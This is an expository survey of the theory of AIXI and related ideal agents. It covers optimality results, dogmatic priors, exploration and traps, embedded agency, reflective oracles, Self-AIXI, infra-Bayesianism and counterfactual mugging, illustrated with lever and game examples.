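Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 5 bits with weight 1/32 and one of 6 bits with weight 1/64. In both, the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 every time. The right lever always gives 0 in the 5-bit program and 1 in the 6-bit program. With three cycles to go, always pulling left has a weighted total reward of 1.5 × 3/64, or 4.5/64. Pulling right first has 1/32 × 1 + 1/64 × 3, or 5/64, because AIXI would switch to the left lever if the right one gave 0 and keep pulling the right one if it gave 1. AIXI therefore pulls right first, but with only one cycle to go it would pull left.

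AIXI, like the gambler with her two slot machines, has no separate rule for exploring. Hutter considers the horizon *m* the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. Later work often replaces the horizon with a discount factor.

### What "optimal" means for AIXI

In 2003 Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program could learn or solve problems significantly faster. He presented this as a claim that still needed a precise statement. He and others have since proved several weaker claims.

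By definition, AIXI maximises expected reward under its own prior, which is an average over environments weighted by that prior. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI need not get the highest reward in any particular environment. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed the same weighted average as a measure of any agent's intelligence, so AIXI automatically gets the top score.

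AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average than AIXI, since every environment has a positive weight.

In 2002 Hutter proved a more informative theorem about self-optimizing policies, whose average reward per cycle approaches the best possible average in every environment of some class. If any policy is self-optimizing for a class, so is the policy that plans with a Bayesian mixture of that class. The theorem covers slot machines, repeated games, and Markov decision processes in which the agent can always get back to any state. It requires a horizon that keeps growing, and the gambler's discount factor was fixed, so it is consistent with her 18% chance of abandoning a good machine. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI's own class, all computable environments,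 because in some of them one wrong action permanently reduces the reward, and no policy is self-optimizing for the whole class.

As AIXI acts in any computable environment, its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability 1. This result applies only to the policy AIXI follows.

### Why good predictions don't ensure good actions

To choose well, an agent has to predict what would happen if it acted differently. Solomonoff's guarantee limits only the errors in predicting what the agent actually observes, so it doesn't cover these predictions. Hutter noted that AIXI's choices would approach the best ones if its predictions for untried actions improved as fast as those for the actions it takes, but that this condition fails in some important environments.

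Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in some computable environments. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its value approaches, over time, the best achievable from its current position.

A simple case shows how an agent can fall short. The left lever again pays 0.5 a day, and the right lever pays nothing until it unlocks, after which it pays 1 a day forever. The agent gives a 50% chance that the right lever will never unlock, 25% that it unlocks on day 1, 12.5% on day 2, and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, switching to a working right lever gains the agent 5 in total, while a failed test loses it 0.5. A test is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the lever works now or ever will is above 1 in 11. After a failed test on day 4, that chance is 1 in 17, and after a later failure it is lower still. So once a test fails on day 4 or later,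 the agent never tests the lever again. If the lever unlocks the next day, the agent will earn half of what it could for the rest of its life, even though it predicts its own income perfectly.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) attributes the problem to discounting, which makes an agent start collecting rewards before it has explored enough to correct its prior.

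### A prior that makes AIXI obey

Leike and Hutter also constructed a prior that can make AIXI follow any computable policy. They call it the dogmatic prior because the agent conforms to avoid hell, a permanent reward of zero.

Suppose the policy is to pull the left lever every day, and AIXI expects this to earn 0.6 of the maximum reward. The prior assigns 99% probability to an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent pulls left, but gives no further reward once the agent does anything else. The other 1% goes to the ordinary mixture.

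| | Threat is real (99%) | No threat (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pulling left | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Do anything else | 0 | At most 1 | At most 0.01 |

AIXI pulls left. Both hypotheses gave the result the same probability, so it is no evidence about the threat, and the 99% never changes. If AIXI pulled the right lever once and received any reward afterwards, it would know that the threat was false. But it will pull the right lever only if it comes to expect almost nothing from the left one, about 0.01 or less.

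The rigged machine *V* in the section on Solomonoff induction did much less damage because the next bit permanently ruled out its false hypothesis. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicts, but an agent may never see what its other actions would have done.

The same prior can make AIXI worse than chance at simple tasks. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy gets only every third bit right. Leike and Hutter point out that an AIXI dogmatic about this policy would get a third of the maximum reward, whereas someone guessing at random would get half. For agents with a finite lifetime, they also describe an indifference prior. Its machine first reads a string of random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all such strings, every action has the same expected reward, so AIXI has no reason to prefer any. *Nonparametric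 General Reinforcement Learning* adds a "Gödel prior", which stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

Leike and Hutter accept that such a machine is an unnatural choice, but no one has a good definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short prefix. This requirement wouldn't exclude much. The dogmatic machine in the example can simulate the ordinary one with about seven extra bits. For the ordinary machine to simulate the dogmatic one, the prefix mainly has to describe the policy, and "always pull left" has a very short description. Markus Müller tried another approach, looking for a stable distribution over machines based on how easily they simulate each other, and found that none exists.

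### How much Pareto optimality is worth

The dogmatic AIXI is still Pareto optimal, but so is an agent that never does anything, because Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

Their proof uses "buddy environments" to show that no policy is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. If a clever policy does better than "always pull left" in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is to pull left and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable because a program can store a finite history and one action. The clever policy does worse in it than "always pull left", and the same argument works with any other policy in place of "always pull left".

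The Legg–Hutter measure has a related problem. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on a measure based on another, and any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score close to the maximum if the measure is based on a suitable machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine. This seems right, because AIXI's expected reward is the highest possible when calculated with its own prior, and so can't be used to argue that the prior is good.

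### Drawing an environment at random

If exploring too little is the problem, a designer can make the agent explore more. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) studied a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent repeats three steps.

1. It draws one environment at random, with chances given by its posterior.
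2. It follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, which is long enough to include nearly all of its discounted future. With a discount factor of 0.9, 44 steps cover 99% of it.
3. It updates on everything it has seen and draws again.

In the lever example, suppose the right lever unlocked just after the agent's last test. Nothing the agent has seen since then counts against this hypothesis, so its probability stays at or above its prior. Each draw has at least that chance of picking it, so the agent eventually tries the right lever. The method also overcomes the dogmatic prior. If each policy runs for 44 steps and one draw in a hundred picks the 1% hypothesis, the agent will disobey after about 4,400 steps on average.

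Leike and colleagues proved that this works for any countable list of environments that includes the true one. The agent gradually learns to predict the results of its actions. Since it might follow the best policy for any environment that still has a substantial posterior probability, it also learns what those policies would achieve. Each environment that remains probable then correctly predicts how well its own best policy would do in the true environment, so that policy is nearly optimal.

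The convergence is in mean, so serious mistakes become rarer but may never stop, and the theorem gives no rate. Leike and colleagues give an example in which treasure may lie at the end of a two-step detour. An agent that starts the detour when there is no treasure should turn back after one step, but under Thompson sampling it is committed to the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses at least 0.045 of the maximum value with each such mistake, and it makes infinitely many of them.

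This exploration can also be a waste, judged by the agent's own prior. Leike and colleagues describe a problem in which one button always gives a reward slightly below 1, exactly one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Suppose there are 101 buttons, the safe one gives 0.99, and the agent will press a button 100 times. A Bayesian agent presses the safe button every time and loses 1 in total compared with someone who knew the best button. Thompson sampling never presses the safe button, because another button is better in every possible environment. Even if the agent draws again after every press, it tries about 50 worthless buttons on average and loses about 50. It eventually finds the best button, but it loses more reward in the search than it gains from finding it.

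*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) compared approximate versions of these agents in a small simulated maze where one tile dispensed rewards. None of the 50 Thompson-sampling runs found the tile in the first 50 steps, while the Bayesian agent started earning rewards much sooner. The result comes from only one maze, but it fits the theory, since a Thompson-sampling agent follows a mistaken guess for a whole horizon before it reconsiders.

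### The danger of exploring everything

A trap is a part of the environment that the agent can't leave. Because asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best it could do from its current position, an agent in a trap where every action gives zero reward counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues therefore warn that the standard gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. An asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore all of them, because any one might contain high rewards.

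In the dogmatic example, the agent that draws environments at random will one day pull the right lever while assigning a 99% probability to permanent ruin. It escapes a superstition if the threat is false but permanently loses 0.6 of the maximum if the threat is true, and it cannot tell which without testing. BayesExp, an earlier repair by Tor Lattimore, adds bursts of exploration meant to gain as much information as possible. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp too must take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

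In 2019 Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter described Inq, an agent that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. With a bounded horizon, its value approaches, with probability 1, the best achievable in every computable environment, which is a stronger guarantee than Thompson sampling has. But the three later proved that any agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem assumes roughly that the true environment offers no "heaven" in which rewards stay close to the maximum. They proposed a more cautious agent that explores by handing control to a mentor, and proved only that it would eventually do about as well as the mentor.

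Traps also rule out the usual guarantees about regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's average regret per step goes to zero, but their proof assumes that the agent can always recover most of the reward it loses through a mistake and that the discounting meets certain conditions.

### Kosoy's case for putting learning at the centre

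Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) starts from AIXI and treats its weaknesses as research problems. She proposes that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. By this standard, the AIXI that expects harm from the right lever hasn't learned that the lever is harmless, however well it predicts the left one. The courier who follows a card has learned what the sign says, even if she has never thought about bridges.

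By this definition, an agent can learn which hypothesis is true only if it comes to act optimally under whichever hypothesis holds. Kosoy therefore wants guarantees for each environment separately, which statisticians call frequentist guarantees, and not just a high average across environments. She argues that we can know which facts an agent can learn, and how much data it needs, only with such guarantees. For example, someone who hopes that an AI system will learn human values needs to know whether it could do so in a practical amount of time.

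Kosoy also argues that we observe only one universe, and an agent that does well on average over many possible ones might do badly in ours. A Bayesian could answer that an agent can only act on an average over its own uncertainty, but this doesn't help a designer who wants to know how well the agent will actually do. Kosoy's other argument is that evolution selected people for gathering berries and running from lions, yet they can design rockets, which suggests some general guarantee behind human intelligence. This is weaker evidence, because a prior that happened to suit our universe could also explain it.

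Kosoy acknowledges that the guarantees are hard to get. The first obstacle she gives is the trap, which she illustrates with nearly the same example that Hutter had used. In environment 1, action A leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and action B leads to 0 forever. In environment 2 the results are reversed. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that chooses A loses nothing in environment 1 and 1,000 in environment 2. One that tosses a coin loses 500 on average in each. No policy can keep its expected loss below 500 in both, and this loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, so no useful regret guarantee is possible. But an agent whose prior gives environment 1 a 90% chance should clearly still choose A.

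Hutter suggested counting this as one wrong decision instead of 1,000 lost rewards, since nobody deserves much blame for a single choice made without the necessary information. That seems a fair way to judge the agent, but it is less helpful to anyone affected by the result.

Kosoy's other example has no traps. An agent types a 20-digit binary password at a terminal. A wrong password sends it back to the start, and the right one lets it collect a reward. There are about a million passwords, so the agent needs about 520,000 attempts on average, or some ten million keystrokes. Yet a short program plus the 20 bits of the password describes the environment completely, and someone who knows the password can get from any state to any other in about 20 keystrokes. Doubling the password to 40 digits multiplies the number of attempts by about a million, which rules out a guarantee that the loss grows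 only moderately with the length of the description and the number of keystrokes needed to get between states.

In prediction, each lost bet removes at least half of the remaining weight in Solomonoff's mixture, whereas a wrong password removes only one possibility in a million. Hutter, who gave a similar example, thought that weak guarantees could still become useful once the agent had got enough information in other ways. For instance, if the agent finds a note with 15 of the password's 20 binary digits, only 32 passwords are left.

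In both examples, Kosoy faults the conventional guarantees rather than the agent. She thinks they are the wrong standard, and that finding the right guarantees is one of the main tasks of a theory of agents.

### Recent defences of AIXI

Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, Legg and Cole Wyeth, still regard AIXI as the best-understood upper limit of machine intelligence. They say it automatically balances exploring and collecting rewards. They add that a fair comparison with a trained language model would first give AIXI the same training data, because AIXI is a learning algorithm.

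They accept that AIXI is uncomputable and that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice. As a remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate predictor or agent on it, which could give a designer a more sensible prior. But data alone wouldn't correct an agent that already had the dogmatic prior, because the threatening environment predicts exactly the same data as the ordinary mixture until the agent disobeys.

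Hutter considered a better defence in 2003. Many people call Gittins's solution to the slot-machine problem optimal, although it depends on a prior and sometimes abandons the better machine. AIXI could be optimal in the same sense. On this view, the dogmatic AIXI reasons correctly, and only its prior is at fault. Anyone who really was 99% sure that pulling the right lever would ruin her forever should not pull it. The 101-button problem supports this view, because the agent that insists on finding the truth does much worse there.

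### What a theorist would have to assume

The defence suits Altair's proposal in one respect because, as with the gambler, a theorist only has to specify AIXI's prior, rewards and way of planning, and can replace a bad prior.

But Altair assumes that the agent has a reasonable world model, and AIXI shows that a model can predict the agent's own experience accurately without being reasonable. The dogmatic agent's model predicts its experience perfectly but is inaccurate about the right lever, where the simulation lemma's guarantee for planning requires accuracy. A theorist who leaves out learning therefore has to assume that the model is also accurate about actions the agent has never taken, at least those that the best policy would take.

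Whether any agent could acquire such a model depends on the environment. An agent that keeps testing can learn the levers that unlock. It can also learn the password, but perhaps not within its lifetime. With the trap, it can find out which action was right only by making an irreversible choice. Kosoy's guarantees would let a theorist identify which of these situations an agent is in, so they are directly relevant to what is fair to assume about the agent's model.

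But her definition doesn't require a theorist to describe how learning happens. It covers only how the agent behaves in each environment, and the courier with the card can satisfy it. Someone could accept Kosoy's demand for guarantees and still follow Altair in leaving the learning process unspecified. Kosoy and Altair disagree more about whether a theory should assume the guarantees or derive them.

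Most of the guarantees in this section also assume that the true environment is on the agent's list. AIXI's list includes only computable environments, but AIXI is uncomputable, so no environment on the list can contain AIXI.

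## An agent that is part of the world it models

AIXI is uncomputable, so its hypotheses don't include any world that contains AIXI itself or a second AIXI that it plays against. In such a world, its learning problem isn't realizable and its strongest guarantees don't apply.

Ordinary programs have a similar problem. Suppose a program considers a million hypotheses, each of which takes up to a second to make a prediction. The program may then need more than eleven days for each prediction, so none of those hypotheses can simulate it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, but an agent can't be more powerful than an environment that contains it.

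### A map that includes the map-maker

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kind of parts, and no clear boundary separates her from it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy embedded.

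An exact model of Emmy's world would include an exact model of Emmy, which would take up all the room she has. A short description of the world might avoid part of this problem. She could, for example, know the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe without being able to work out tomorrow's weather. But to apply Bayes' rule, she needs the probability of her observations under each hypothesis, and she can't calculate that if she doesn't know what the hypothesis implies.

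Even with unlimited memory, an agent could face a problem of self-reference. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to map the final route of an unfinished road, but the builders will read her map and build the road somewhere else, so any route she draws will be wrong.

Without realizability, Emmy's posterior may swing back and forth forever, as it can for a coin whose true chance of heads is not among the hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant say her probabilities also may not match the frequencies of events, and she may misjudge hidden quantities and causes. They don't know whether AIXI acts well without realizability, because all the existing proofs about its actions assume realizability.

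One commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, an illustrated version of part of this work, doubts that a theory like AIXI for embedded agents is possible. Such theories define the ideal as searching through a set of practical strategies and following the best one, which is usually not practical itself. Any averaging over models that a computer can do already happens inside one of those strategies, so the ideal describes only the extra benefit of averaging that no computer can do. Another commenter replied that searching every line of play in chess is equally impractical, yet programs play decently by searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning. The reply shows that an unreachable ideal can suggest a good method, but the first commenter is right that such an ideal can't explain why one approximation works better than another.

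Embedding also weakens the earlier argument that a theorist can leave out learning because a full world model already contains every update. An embedded agent can't hold a full model. It will sometimes have to consider a possibility it never assigned a probability, and Bayes' rule doesn't cover that case.

### When AIXI tries to predict itself

Researchers have often said that AIXI would fail if it were part of the world it models, but they have rarely tried to prove it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) tries to do so for a variant called joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs that its hypotheses don't have to explain. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole sequence of actions and observations, as if a single process produced both. Its own actions then count as evidence about the world, because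 each action shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted it.

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in a simple environment where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They prove that for some endless sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes permanently confident of the next reward, and the probability it gives to the whole series of rewards falls to zero. With ordinary AIXI's mixture, that probability always stays above a fixed positive value, because one of the programs in the mixture copies each action to the reward.

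This failure may never happen in practice. It requires an uncomputable sequence of actions, which an adversary chooses in the proof, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also show that if the predictor's probabilities are rescaled at each step to sum to one, joint AIXI learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. The original predictor must therefore fail because it keeps predicting that the sequence will stop, not because it predicts the wrong reward. It is not known whether rescaling also works in environments that involve chance.

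### Players who learn about each other

Other agents can make a problem unrealizable even for a player who never has to predict herself. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a theorem about games that the same players repeat forever. It assumes that each player knows her own payoffs, sees what the others do, and always plays a best response to her beliefs about their strategies. It also assumes that these beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using. Under these assumptions, play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing only her own strategy.

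The reason is Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on the merging of opinions. A player who doesn't rule out what the others are doing comes to predict the game correctly, and then her best response to her beliefs is nearly a best response to their actual strategies.

A grain of truth is hard to guarantee, because each player's strategy depends on her beliefs about the others. Kalai and Lehrer's example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects each day. A player always does better that day by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until day *t* or until the other player defects, then defect forever", including the one that never defects first. If a player becomes sure that her opponent will start defecting on day 10, her best reply may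 be to start on day 9, which is also one of these strategies. So each player's best response is always a strategy that the other considers possible.

This no longer holds if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. As Leike and colleagues point out, the best response may then be a strategy that isn't on the list. A player who has defected against tit-for-tat may want to start cooperating again, which none of the original strategies do. Adding the missing strategy changes the best responses again, and so on. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

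### Reflective oracles

Players can't solve the problem by running each other's programs, because if Ada's program simulates Ben's and Ben's simulates Ada's, neither ever finishes. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed letting both programs consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle.

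The oracle takes a program, an input and a number *p*, and answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. If the program always finishes, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is greater than *p* and no when it is smaller, and it may answer at random when the two are equal. But some programs may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes. The oracle must answer yes for any *p* below 0.3 and no for any *p* above 0.5. For any *p* in between, it may give either answer, because the remaining 0.2 doesn't belong to either output.

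The oracle avoids the paradox of the road map because it can answer at random. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite answer would always be wrong. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the random answer is allowed.

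A player can also use the oracle to choose. Suppose action A has an expected value of 0.6 and action B one of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{1+V(A)-V(B)}{2}=0.55$$

and asks whether this is greater than one half. It is, so she takes A. If the two actions have equal values, the oracle may choose between them at random. This matters in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time.

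Leike and colleagues used these oracles to build a class of environments that includes every computable one, as well as those containing Bayesian agents that reason about the same class. A Bayesian mixture over the class is itself in the class, and so are its best policies. An AIXI-like agent built this way can therefore consider the hypothesis that its world contains other agents like itself.

They also showed that an ordinary computer can approximate one such oracle. The algorithm builds longer and longer tables of provisional answers and revises them when it finds an inconsistency. Each answer eventually settles, but nobody can tell in general when it has.

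A grain of truth doesn't protect players from bad priors if they don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give the dogmatic prior from the previous section to two players of matching pennies. One expects ruin unless she repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other expects ruin unless he always plays heads. She wins two thirds of the rounds and he wins one third, which is enough that neither risks deviating. He could win far more by learning her pattern, so they never reach an equilibrium. If both players use Thompson sampling instead, they explore enough that the probability that each plays a nearly best response approaches 1.

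### The 2025 solution and its shared oracle

The 2016 paper stated that its class also met Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but did not fully prove it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) supplies the proof. It constructs one strategy that gives every course of play at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any strategy in the class gives it. If each player uses this strategy as her model of each opponent and plays a best response to it, then play in a known repeated game with computable payoffs comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability 1. The players don't have to know that their opponents are Bayesian, although the earlier paper had claimed that they do.

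Wyeth and colleagues' result is compatible with John Nachbar's theorem, one of several impossibility theorems it seems to contradict. Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can satisfy four conditions at once, and their class violates one of them, purity. Purity requires that for every randomised strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy in the class always picks actions that the randomised one plays with at least some minimum probability. Their class contains an unpredictable strategy that no deterministic strategy in the class can follow forever.

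Dean Foster and Peyton Young had raised a different difficulty. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs of matching pennies, the two actions almost never have exactly equal values. A rational player then has no reason to randomise and becomes predictable. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. This removes the contradiction but shows how much the equilibrium depends on the oracle.

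Vanessa Kosoy objects to reflective oracles because all the agents have to share the same one. Two valid oracles can disagree. For the program that finishes only 80% of the time, one oracle could treat the probability of a 1 as 0.35 and another could treat it as 0.45. An agent using one oracle may therefore assign zero probability to the behaviour of an agent using the other. Wyeth and colleagues concede that the assumption of a shared oracle is critical and hard to justify, but suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The objection seems decisive against using the theorem to explain how strangers come to understand each other, because agents that share an oracle already have a great deal in common.

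### Agents that predict their own actions

A single agent that models itself can safely use one oracle for everything, but predicting its own actions can leave it unable to evaluate the alternatives. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and is certain it will take the $5. To evaluate taking the $10, it has to condition on an event with probability zero, and the resulting conditional probability is undefined.

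Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that gets this choice wrong by valid reasoning. It searches for a proof that taking $5 yields 5 and taking $10 yields 0, and takes the $5 if it finds one. If such a proof existed, the program would take the $5. The claim about the $10 would then be true, because in logic any "if" statement with a false condition is true. It follows by Löb's theorem that such a proof does exist, so a program that searches for long enough will find it and take the $5.

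An agent can avoid certainty about its own actions by occasionally acting at random, but the results of a random act can mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read her character. An unpredictable, one-off theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer would reject her if she had a habit of stealing. So a random theft wouldn't show her what happens to people who steal as a policy.

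*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces most of its planning with predictions of its own actions. It has two mixtures, one over environments and one over policies it might turn out to have. AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, whereas Self-AIXI predicts what it will do later and picks the best action now given that prediction.

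The difference can change Self-AIXI's first move. In the previous section, AIXI had three pulls left on two levers. The safe lever always paid 0.5, while the uncertain one had a one-in-three chance of always paying 1 and otherwise paid nothing. AIXI tried the uncertain lever first because it would use the result to choose its last two pulls. Suppose Self-AIXI instead expects to choose at random on those two pulls. It then expects a total of 1.33 if it starts with the safe lever and 1.17 if it starts with the uncertain one, so it starts with the safe one. As it sees itself choose good actions, it comes to expect them from itself, and its estimates improve.

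Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's real policy is one of those it considers. The second is that, after any action it could take, its expected shortfall compared with the best policy is not much larger than after the action it does take. At a discount factor of 0.9, this means less than 11% larger. They also compared simple approximations of the two agents in five environments, and the Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in two.

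Wyeth and colleagues noticed that nobody had found a class of policies that meets the first assumption, and they used reflective oracles to construct one. They didnl't do the same for the second assumption, and noted that nobody has shown it to hold for any choice of policies and environments. Like the assumption that caused problems for AIXI, it concerns actions the agent doesn't take. Even if both assumptions hold, Self-AIXI only becomes as good as AIXI, and it depends on the prior in the same way.

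Self-AIXI complicates Altair's proposal. The example of the gambler with two slot machines showed that all of an ideal agent's learning can be reduced to planning. Self-AIXI, however, replaces most of its planning with learning, so a theory that omits how it learns would also omit how it comes to act well.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself. Like joint AIXI, these agents predict their own actions and observations together. Reflective oracles ensure that an agent's hypotheses include its own behaviour. Because universes containing similar agents have shorter descriptions, a prior that favours simplicity leads an agent to expect others to resemble it.

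This expectation can lead to cooperation. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. If *q* is the agent's probability that the other player will make the same choice, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth *q* + 4(1−*q*), so cooperating is better when *q* is above two thirds. An agent playing an exact copy of itself would cooperate, whereas under standard game theory it should defect because neither player's choice causes the other's.

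Meulemans and colleagues report a proof that such agents, given a grain of truth, converge to subjective embedded equilibria, where each agent's policy is nearly the best response according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Reaching such an equilibrium does not guarantee good results, because an agent that overestimates its similarity to another may cooperate when the other defects.

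### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism is a different approach to unrealizable problems. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in the worst case across the set. A hypothesis can then describe one regularity and leave everything else open. For example, "the reward always equals the action" can be the set of all distributions with that property, whatever probabilities they assign to the actions. A hypothesis is correct if its set contains the true distribution, so an agent can have a correct hypothesis about a world it is too small to model.

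The agent needs an unusual way of updating. Suppose a third of the balls in a bag are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player draws a ball without seeing it. If it is yellow, she wins £90. If it isn't, she is told so and guesses whether it is red or black. She wins £90 if she guesses correctly.

| | Guess red | Guess black |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, judged before the draw | £30 | £60 |
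| Worst case, after updating each distribution separately | £30 | £0 |

Before the draw, planning to guess black guarantees her a two-thirds chance of winning, because she loses only if the ball is red. If she plans to guess red, she loses whenever the ball is black, which could happen two thirds of the time. But once she hears that the ball isn't yellow, she has to consider that the bag may contain no black balls, so she switches to red, even though she had already allowed for hearing this when she chose black as her best plan.

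Kosoy and Appel's rule avoids this by also keeping, for each distribution, the probability it gave to the observation and the expected reward from the outcomes that didn't happen. If the bag has no black balls, guessing black earns nothing now, but the plan would have earned £60 on average from yellow balls. With that included, guessing black still has a worst case of £60, so the player sticks to her plan.

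This caution has a drawback. If the player could bet only on black, with nothing for a yellow ball, she would value the bet at zero, while a Bayesian who considered black and yellow equally likely would value it at £30. The theorist still has to choose the sets, too. A very large set almost certainly contains the truth, but its worst case may be so bad that it guarantees the agent nothing.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is Kosoy's extension of infra-Bayesianism to agents inside a physical universe. Wyeth and Hutter count it among the more extreme departures from AIXI, but learning remains central, as Kosoy's agenda recommends, because the agent still has to discover which of its partial hypotheses are true.

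### Counterfactual mugging

In 2009, Vladimir Nesov described a case in which ordinary Bayesian updating also leads an agent to abandon its best plan. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for £100. If it lands heads, he pays the agent £10,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid after tails.

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
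| An agent who would pay | £10,000 | −£100 | £4,950 |
| An agent who would refuse | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Before the toss, an agent should want to be someone who pays, but once she has seen tails, paying only loses her £100. This conflict arises even if the predictor is imperfect. Being someone who pays is better on average as long as he is right more than 50.5% of the time.

The gambler made the same choices whether she planned in advance or updated first, but only because how she would respond to one observation didn't affect her reward after another. Here, the agent's response to tails determines her reward after heads. An agent who updates on tails before choosing gives that reward no weight.

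Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent follows the policy that looked best before she made any observations, so she pays. Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent game in which this seems less strange. Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. He then states his probability that it is high, and she loses that probability squared, in dollars. If she has a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents every time, so she does better on average by hiding even her low cards.

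A critic can accept all this and still refuse to pay the predictor. If the agent hears about the game before the toss, she should commit to paying, perhaps by signing a contract. But if she first hears about it after the coin lands tails, nothing she does can win her the £10,000, and the critic sees no reason to honour an agreement she never made. A supporter replies that the predictor rewards the disposition to pay, with or without a contract. They disagree about whether to judge a choice by its own expected results or by those of the policy it belongs to, and the £4,950 calculation can't settle that.

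It is also unclear how far back the agent should go. Suppose she learns that the coin had two tails, though she would once have thought two heads equally likely. From that earlier point of view, paying still has an expected value of £4,950, so an agent who goes back far enough pays even though the coin could never have landed heads. If she goes all the way back to her earliest prior, she will keep choosing by it however much she learns about its mistakes.

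Demski and Garrabrant worry mainly that the earlier self has to foresee every situation, which an embedded agent can't do. The number of policies is also enormous. Ten yes-or-no observations give 1,024 possible histories, and choosing between two actions after each one gives 2^1,024 policies. The agent can consider the histories one at a time when no one predicts her, but a predictor may force her to consider them together.

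The agent who pays still benefits from learning. She needs to know that the coin landed tails, since she pays only then, and other information can help her too. Suppose half of the people who offer this game are frauds who take the £100 after tails but never pay after heads. An agent who can't tell who is a fraud should still be willing to pay, with an expected gain of £2,450. If she can find out before the toss, she will pay only the genuine predictors, and her expected gain rises to £2,475.

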